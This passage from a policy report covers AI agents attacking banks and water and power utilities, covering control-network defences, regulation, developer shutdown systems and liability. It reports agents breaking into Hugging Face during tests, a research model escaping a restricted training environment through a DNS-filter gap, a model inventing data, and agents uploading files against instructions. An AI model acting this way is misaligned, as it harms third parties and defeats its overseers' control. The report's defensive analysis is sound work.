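2. An operator at the utility opens the connection, which otherwise stays off.
3. The contractor logs in to an intermediate computer with a password and a physical key, and works from there.
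4. The operator watches and can cut the session off, and the computer records it.
5. The connection closes by itself when the time is up.

This would stop an agent that had stolen a contractor's password from entering whenever it liked. It would also limit a contractor's own maintenance agent to the one controller it was supposed to repair.

An operator supervising a specialist may not understand what the specialist is doing to a controller, and an agent could send hundreds of commands before anyone had read the first. The intermediate computer should therefore also restrict which commands it passes on and how quickly. The most likely failure is that someone leaves the connection open during an emergency at night so that the contractor can get back in.

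### Monitoring inside the control network

If an agent gets into the control network, monitoring gives staff a chance to find it before it changes anything important. The safest method is passive monitoring, in which a device receives a copy of the network's traffic but never sends messages to the controllers, so it can't disrupt them.

Monitoring is in some ways easier at a utility than at a bank. The same few machines exchange the same few messages all day, so a computer that suddenly starts sending commands to a pump stands out. An agent that tried everything, as the July agents did, would be easy to notice.

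A more patient agent might not be detected. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. An agent that took over an engineer's computer could also send commands that looked normal. Even a clear alert won't help if a town's only water operator is asleep when it arrives.

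Traffic monitoring can also miss a change that an intruder made earlier. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* recommends comparing the program running in each controller with a known good copy, which is possible only if the utility still has one. The check should include reusable blocks of code, because altering one block changes every program that uses it. The FBI reports that at least one organisation discovered altered files this year after noticing differences between its sites' programs.

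### Physical limits and safety systems

Some safeguards work even if an agent controls the whole network, because changing them takes a person with a key or a spanner.

Many controllers have a key switch on the front. In the "run" position, the controller runs its program but does not accept a new one. EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) advised water companies in March to keep their controllers in this mode. The switch usually does not block changes to ordinary values, such as the level at which a pump starts, because operators need to adjust them. The agents in PLCBench changed values of this kind. Staff also forget to turn the key back. At the Saudi plant where attackers used Triton in 2017, the safety controllers' switches were in the position that allows reprogramming.

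Physical limits can stop an attack at the last step, when a false command would otherwise cause damage. A float switch wired into a pump's power supply cuts the power when the tank is full, even if the controller is signaling the pump to run. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. A water company can also choose a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at its maximum setting.

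These protections have to be separate from the controller. WaterISAC warns that an attacker inside a controller could disable its shutdown and alarm functions and let the plant become unsafe without alerting anyone. Mechanical parts can stick, so someone has to test them. A safety system that stops the equipment still interrupts the supply.

### Running by hand and restarting

Manual operation does not stop an intrusion. It shortens the outage, or prevents one if staff reach the equipment before the stored water runs out. The time they need is roughly:

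Time = (number of sites ÷ number of crews) × time per site

Suppose a water company has 24 pumping stations and enough stored water for 10 hours. A practised crew takes 45 minutes to drive to a station and start its pump by hand, and can then leave it running. A crew that has never done it takes 90 minutes.

| Crews | Practised (45 minutes per site) | Unpractised (90 minutes per site) |
|---|---|---|
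| 1 | 18 hours | 36 hours |
| 2 | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |

With two crews, whether some customers lose their water depends on whether the crews have practiced. The example is optimistic because it leaves out crew fatigue and the return visits that many pumps need.

The summer's attacks forced some utilities to operate by hand for a sustained period, according to WaterISAC. In Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Willson reports that officials asked residents to save water and had the system running again within hours.

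Utilities also need to practice restarting. When water pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a company may have to flush them and test the water before telling people it is safe to drink. A power company that has lost its whole network has to begin with generators that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect customers in small groups so that supply and demand stay matched. In either case, staff should block the route the agent used to get in before they reconnect the controls, or the agent may come back.

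### Which utilities have to take these measures

Rules for utilities vary far more than those for large banks. In the United States, they depend on whether the company sells electricity or water and, for electricity, on which part of the grid it runs.

| Utilities | Main security rule | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk grid (large power stations and high-voltage lines) | NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards | Protected network boundaries, controlled remote access, recovery plans | Lighter duties for sites with less effect on the grid |
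| US local electricity distribution | Mostly state rules | Varies by state | No general federal standard |
| US drinking water | Federal drinking water law | Risk assessments and emergency plans for systems serving more than 3,300 people | No general duty to adopt particular security measures |
| EU energy, drinking water and wastewater | NIS2 | Risk management, including access control, backups and supplier security | Most small companies |

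NERC's standards are the most detailed. They require outside users of the more important sites to connect through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. Companies must check for new software fixes at least every 35 days, then either install them or write a plan to reduce the risk without them. The plan is useful when equipment can't be shut down to install a fix. A newer standard, CIP-015, will require the most important sites to monitor traffic inside their control networks, with the first deadlines in 2028. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

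But federal law leaves local distribution largely to the states, and the companies attacked in Ukraine in 2015 were distribution companies. A similar attack in the United States could hit systems that the strictest rules don't cover. The exemption exists because a single small distributor matters little to the national grid. That reasoning would be weaker if an agent could repeat one method at dozens of them.

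The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has little power to require water utilities to improve their security. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), explain that in 2023 the agency tried to interpret its existing rules as including cybersecurity duties, but withdrew the interpretation after the industry objected and opponents went to court. The EPA can still order a utility to deal with a critical flaw in an emergency. About 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of those are outside its authority.

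The three also write that about 80% of US water systems lack "basic cyber hygiene", a rough figure they take from a senator's press release. It does not mean that an agent could reach the controls of 80% of systems. The figures on exposed controllers are better evidence of the danger that an agent could reach a system's controls.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers electricity and water, and makes a company's managers responsible for its security. It applies mainly to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in yearly turnover. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the directive sets out broad duties and leaves much of the detail to national law. It does not require a one-way link, for example, so two companies could comply while having very different levels of protection. Several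 countries also missed the October 2024 deadline to pass their national laws.

### Help for utilities without security staff

On 31 August the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that offers Texas water utilities free security services. Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, lists 13 companies taking part, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. Officials had already been planning the programme for months when the summer's attacks happened.

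Utilities that join Texas's cybersecurity pilot get a security assessment and hands-on help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the announcement doesn't give the number the pilot will reach. The White House may extend the pilot to other states.

In October, Anthropic (2026) started a programme that gives models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect industrial equipment. The first partners include Dragos, Accenture and Rockwell Automation, a maker of controllers. OpenAI also provides its technology free to businesses and governments for defence (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

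Anthropic concedes that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Finding another flaw in a controller helps little if its manufacturer no longer issues fixes. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) adds that it is unclear how the partners will test repairs without disrupting a utility, or who will pay for the computing. The models may be more useful for work that doesn't touch the equipment, such as checking old firewall rules for forgotten exceptions or comparing controller programs with their saved copies.

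Representative Josh Gottheimer and sponsors from both parties have a similar proposal. CISA would run a $100 million pilot that gives infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models, as Starks (2026) reported in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.

The most practical help for a small utility may come from the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, which Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute set up in October with $10 million. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation will give up to 500 utilities Dragos' monitoring tools, help from Accenture to install and run them, and staff training from SANS. The help has no time limit. Water, electricity and gas utilities can apply if their annual revenue is below $100 million, which the founders say is true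 of 97% of US utilities.

The money comes to $20,000 per utility. *Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute Launch Foundation to Strengthen Cyber Defenses* says the foundation will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. If that refers to the first 500 utilities, they serve an average of more than 200,000 people each, so most of them can't be the tiny systems with the fewest staff.

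The founders also have a commercial interest, since a utility that learns to use Dragos' tools may later recommend or buy them. Accenture has a majority investment in Dragos, according to *The relationship between partner and vendor has to be "symbiotic"* (Mallis, 2026). These interests are a reason to watch prices if the free offer ends, but hardly a reason for a town with no monitoring to refuse the offer.

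Greig also describes a National Rural Water Association programme in which five companies that monitor customers' networks for signs of attack have agreed to share information about threats and fixes. Such monitoring could give a small utility someone to see alerts that arrive at night.

### Mandates or money

American politicians have argued for about two decades over whether to make water utilities meet minimum security standards. The Water Cyber Shield Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced in August, would let the EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses it finds and require large ones to undergo security evaluations. Kramer and his co-authors say it would also set standards that vary with a utility's size and would provide $600 million a year. Three House Democrats introduced a House version on 4 December, according to Targeted News Service.

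Supporters of mandates can point to how simple the summer's attacks were. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the missing protections were "basic cybersecurity controls we've known about for, honestly, decades". Those utilities had not adopted them despite years of voluntary advice.

Republicans and the water industry have long opposed such standards, mainly because of their demands on the smallest systems. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible, called the attacks "frightening" but told Willson that the answer was more resources. She said many utilities "don't know what to ask for". A town with one water operator can't comply with a long rulebook, and may pay a consultant to fill in forms without unplugging the modem.

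That is a strong argument against applying NERC-style rules to every village, but a weaker one against requiring utilities to do a few things, such as find and disconnect exposed controllers, replace default passwords and keep a good copy of each program. Voluntary help also doesn't reach every utility. One that doesn't know about its contractor's modem has little reason to apply for help, and WaterISAC's notice shows that better-funded utilities can overlook exposed controllers too.

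Funding utilities without imposing duties on them would also leave each one with little money. Kramer and his co-authors count about 50,000 water systems of all sizes, so $600 million a year, divided equally, would give each system $12,000. That would not pay for a security specialist, but it could pay a contractor to remove an exposed modem and help fund a shared monitoring service.

The three favour a combination: stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. They think the Texas pilot is well meant but doesn't address the underlying problems. Their plan fits the evidence better than mandates or funding alone, because large utilities can hire people to carry out a mandate and most small ones can't. Small utilities would still need some basic requirements, because otherwise an agent could look for the ones that had never asked for help.

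## What AI developers and governments would have to change

A bank or a utility can lock an AI agent out of its systems, but only the people running the agent can switch it off. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told Axios that company boards should know whether they could spot an AI inside their network and shut it down fast. After an accident like July's, shutting it down would depend largely on the agent's developer.

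### What OpenAI changed after July

As a first step, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra, a model in development, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

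A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up and escaped a restricted training environment. The mechanism for stopping the model then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This happened two months after the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was already tightening its controls, so it would be unwise to treat the repairs as finished.

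By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system called Control Room now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if the system itself goes down. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of models that use tools, which takes about 20% as much computing as the work they monitor.

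OpenAI also wants a safety case before it continues any advanced training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine OpenAI's work from the inside. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

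For a bank or a utility, the time the whole process takes matters more than the 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the work if they can't. In July the agents took more than six hours to get from their first command at Hugging Face to administrator access, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented most of the damage.

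Taking an hour to shut down an agent could be too long at a utility. In nearly a third of the PLCBench runs, the agent forced the simulated process into a harmful state within an hour, though a real agent would first have to find a connection to the controller. OpenAI is working towards shutting models down automatically in severe cases, without waiting for staff. If an agent could reach a pump, automatic shutdown would be well worth some false alarms.

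Halting the agent also leaves its changes in place, and an agent stopped halfway through changing a set of bank records may leave them inconsistent. The bank or utility therefore needs to know when the developer stopped the agent and what the agent had been doing.

Some changes would be easy for developers to make. Test designers can give their targets internet names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, to avoid the coincidences of name behind several of this year's break-ins. They can also keep the instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A test of maximum hacking ability has to leave out some safeguards, but it can probably keep the instruction to stay within bounds.

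Rules that cover only hacking tests would not be enough. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code for exposed keys and then invented earnings data it could not find. In another case, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it. If the workbook had held bank customers' details, the agents would have published them.

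### A duty to warn the victim

The September disclosures came with a timetable for future ones. OpenAI plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties, such as a break-in at a bank, will usually take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice sooner. The timetable covers public reports, not private warnings. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but it did so voluntarily, and another developer might wait for legal advice.

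Existing law does little to close this gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it would comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The California law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers loss of control that injures or kills people, so a quiet theft of bank records might not count. Even if it did, the developer would have to tell an authority, not the bank.

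A duty to warn would require the developer to contact the victim as soon as it had credible evidence that its agent had entered the victim's systems or obtained the victim's credentials. The warning would list the accounts and network addresses the agent had used, the times, and any files it had left behind. The victim could then cancel the right credentials within minutes, without first working out who had attacked it.

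The developer would also need to know whom to call. Anthropic failed to reach one of the victims of its models, and a small water company may have nobody on duty at night. The caller would have to prove their identity, since a criminal could otherwise pose as an AI company and persuade a utility to shut down its controls. Industry bodies such as WaterISAC could keep a list of verified contacts and pass on warnings to members.

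A line in the other direction would help a bank that had found an intruder but did not know who was running it. The bank could send every large developer the network addresses involved and digests of the stolen keys. Each developer would calculate digests of the keys in its own logs and look for a match, so the bank would not have to reveal the keys. This search could have matched the network name that Hugging Face came across in July. It would not find a criminal running a downloaded model on private machines.

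### Whether an unintended break-in is a crime

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the July agents' actions would probably have broken it if a person had carried them out. But most offences under the Act require somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that prosecutors might have a way around this. One clause covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The paper suggests that a company could be reckless if it removed a powerful model's safeguards, told it to exploit software and left it a route to the internet. However, recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that someone intended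 the entry.

The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. Schneier on Security asked how OpenAI's case differed, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, which is an important difference. In the other case, a court let a claim against Porsche proceed after a software update caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

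Intent would be easier to prove if a developer found its agents inside a bank's systems and let them carry on. In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. His executive order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot remove the need to prove intent.

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but they too have to show a violation. The same provision bars claims for negligent software design, and an AI developer would surely cite that bar in its defence.

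### What a negligence claim would require

Victims would more likely sue for negligence, which does not depend on intent. They would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Legal experts told Independent Tribune that this becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more common. A developer whose agent broke into a bank next year could not call the attack unprecedented, as OpenAI could with July's attack.

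American judges sometimes explain the standard with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

A precaution is worth taking if its cost (B) is less than the reduction in the chance of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that isolating a test properly costs $10 million. If the agent could reach a large bank and cause the $1.35 billion loss in the earlier example, isolation would need to lower the chance of that loss by about 0.74 percentage points to be worth the money. For the $96 million power cut, the figure is about 10 points, though it would be much lower if the calculation included deaths. If the worst outcome were a $10 million loss at a software company, isolation would have to reduce the chance of a break-in from 100% to zero. The formula shows why a developer might have to spend more on precautions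 when its agent could reach a bank or utility, although courts don't decide cases by arithmetic.

Some victims might not be compensated even if they proved that the AI's developer was careless. Many US courts refuse to make a careless party compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as a shop's missed sales during a blackout. People with physical injuries have a better chance, but courts limit their claims too. After New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs sued the power company. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed him no duty there, because his landlord was the customer for the stair lighting. An AI developer would probably make a similar argument, since it has no contract with any of a utility's customers.

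### Who repays customers, and what insurers exclude

A customer who loses money from an account can be repaid without waiting for such a lawsuit. US rules normally limit the customer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft, and to $500 if they take longer. The bank covers the rest and can try to recover it from whoever was responsible. Customers can lose more if they take over 60 days to report a false payment on their statement.

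Customers who have given their login to another person have less protection, because that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear whether the same applies to an AI agent, and a bank facing thousands of refunds would have good reason to argue that it does. Businesses also have less protection. A bank can often refuse to refund a company if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. Deposit insurance does not help in either case, because it covers bank failures, not theft from accounts.

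The bank's own insurance may have gaps. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state attacks that seriously impair another country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or telephone network, so a bank that lost a day's business because an agent attacked the local power company might receive nothing. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

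Under these exclusions, if a government mistakenly blamed another state for an attack by an AI that had escaped from a test, the bank's insurer could refuse to pay or wait for an investigation. The developer could establish who was responsible by coming forward quickly, but the bank could then sue it.

### Why the victims would probably go to court

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what the agents had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He did not file a lawsuit or ask for cash.

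Delangue could take this approach because most of the loss was his company's own. A bank can waive its own claims against a developer, but not its customers' claims. With 50 million customers, somebody would almost certainly bring a class action that named the bank as a defendant. The bank's shareholders might also sue if it let the developer off lightly. The $100 million would come to $2 per customer, compared with the $23 of harm in the earlier example.

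Even the request for openness would be hard to meet. Records of agents searching a bank's database would contain customers' private details, so the developer could not publish them in full. Records of a break-in at a utility might show other attackers how to reach its controllers. Lawyers would probably tell the developer and the bank or utility to share less than OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

### How quickly governments have acted before

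Three earlier American events give a rough idea of how soon new rules might follow:

| Event | First binding change | Time taken | Later change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in the US and Canada, August 2003 | Law allowing mandatory grid standards, August 2005 | 2 years | Standards become enforceable, June 2007 | 3 years 10 months |
| Equifax announces its data theft, September 2017 | Law making credit freezes free, May 2018 | 8 months | Main parts of the FTC's tighter security rules take effect, June 2023 | 5 years 9 months |
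| Colonial Pipeline shuts down, May 2021 | First pipeline security directive, May 2021 | 3 weeks | Second directive, July 2021 | About 11 weeks |

An accidental blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Power lines sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in one company's control room. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary, and plans to make them binding had been stalled in Congress for years. Even after the blackout, Congress took two years to pass the law.

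The pipeline directives came much faster because the Transportation Security Administration already had the power to issue them. The first required pipeline companies to report incidents within 12 hours and name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. A similar contact at every AI developer and large utility would meet much of the need for a warning line. The agency wrote the second directive too quickly and had to loosen it after companies complained that its detailed instructions did not suit their equipment.

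The changes after Equifax were slower and narrower. A free credit freeze makes fraudulent loans harder to get by stopping lenders from seeing a customer's credit record, but customers have to arrange it themselves. The FTC had started reviewing its security rules before the theft, so the theft was not the only reason for them.

If the same pattern held, an accident at a bank would bring new demands on banks within weeks, since their supervisors already have wide powers. New demands on water utilities would take longer because the EPA has so few powers. New duties for AI developers could take a year or more if Congress had to pass a law, but the government can sometimes use an existing power instead. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that in June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around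 one model's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later.

Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. They are famous partly because new rules followed, and a list of serious incidents that changed nothing would make governments look slower. The cases also differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The Colonial attack caused queues at filling stations, but the industry's regulator was also ready to act. All three cases happened in the United States, and none involved an AI developer.

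### Mandatory outside testing

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called in July for regular, mandatory independent testing of AI models and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a mandatory federal testing programme in 2025. In July the White House was considering a milder option, an industry-run body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that such a scheme could start as voluntary and become mandatory once its tests proved reliable.

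The case for outside testing is that developers have a commercial reason to continue their work despite warning signs. OpenAI's staff saw such signs in May and June and let the work continue. Outside testers with no product to launch might have stopped it.

But two outside testers, Irregular and AISI, also lost control of agents this year. A test before release would also have missed the main model behind the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release that research model. Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it leaves out models that companies use internally. A mandatory scheme would therefore do more for banks and utilities if inspectors also checked how developers contain their internal models, instead of only adding more hacking tests.

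David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, objected to safety rules in general, arguing that the largest companies want rules so complicated that only they can follow them. That is a fair worry about a long rulebook for every AI company, but it matters less for a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the most capable models.

### Licences for dangerous tests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency could license the most capable models. A narrower scheme would license only dangerous tests, just as American laboratories must register and accept inspections before working with certain deadly germs. To get a licence, a developer might have to show that the test has no route to the internet, that its targets have names no real company could use, and that staff have practised stopping it.

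Such a licence would apply at the point where several of this year's accidents began, without delaying ordinary products. It could also require the developer to keep a contact line to banks and utilities.

Licensing hacking tests would miss some misbehaviour, because agents also misbehave during training. The model that escaped in September was in a training environment, and the first notes between OpenAI's agents appeared during ordinary training runs. A developer might also relabel a test to avoid the paperwork, and long waits for a licence could leave everyone unaware of what a new model can do. The US government currently opposes licensing. Trump's June order invited developers to share models before release but stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

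### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its agent caused, even if the developer had been careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for applying this rule to training and releasing the most advanced AI systems, as US courts already do to blasting with explosives. Water customers, who can't know how OpenAI sets up its tests, would no longer have to prove that the set-up was careless. The developer would also have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of.

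The EU is moving slightly in this direction. From 9 December 2026, new rules will make software companies strictly liable to individuals for certain harms from defective products, including injury and the destruction or corruption of personal data. The rules apply to products on the market, so they probably wouldn't cover an internal research model like the one in July. They might also not cover copying a customer's records without changing them.

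Critics can reply that developers will admit less if they have to pay for everything they admit. OpenAI's detailed account of what happened in July would have helped anyone suing the company. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making penalties much heavier for developers that hide incidents. A long national blackout could also cost more than a smaller AI company is worth, so lawmakers would need to combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, as US law does for nuclear power stations. Insurers, however, are currently becoming less willing to cover AI risks.

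### A halt to frontier development

Public Citizen and other nonprofits want a court to stop the most advanced AI development. In November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". If developers cannot reliably contain the models they have, building stronger ones puts outsiders at risk without their consent. OpenAI has promised to support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

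A halt would not remove the models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models from last summer, and the best downloadable models are only months behind. A court in California also has no power over developers in China. A halt would give banks and utilities time to improve their defences, but that time would help many utilities only if it came with money or a legal duty.

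### Wider access for defenders

Others think defenders should have better models. After Hugging Face's investigators had to use a Chinese model, Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States should support American open models that can compete with China's.

OpenAI prefers to control who gets access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and power companies, local governments, community banks and other organisations with few security staff. About 2,000 approved organisations and teams already use its defensive tools. Utilities that together serve more than half of the US population attended a meeting about the tools in September.

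The offer is less generous than the headline figure suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reports that the offer is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. A bank may make useful repairs with it in that time, but it will help a water company less if no fix is available for its controllers.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, and those that deploy or use them to each secure the systems they control. This is reasonable, since an exposed modem is dangerous no matter who finds it. But it would also let a developer argue that a hacked utility shared the blame.

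Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models, and thinks that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them." A large bank could probably manage with controlled access to a commercial model, if the model did not refuse to read the bank's logs of the attack. A small utility would need the government to supply people as well as software.
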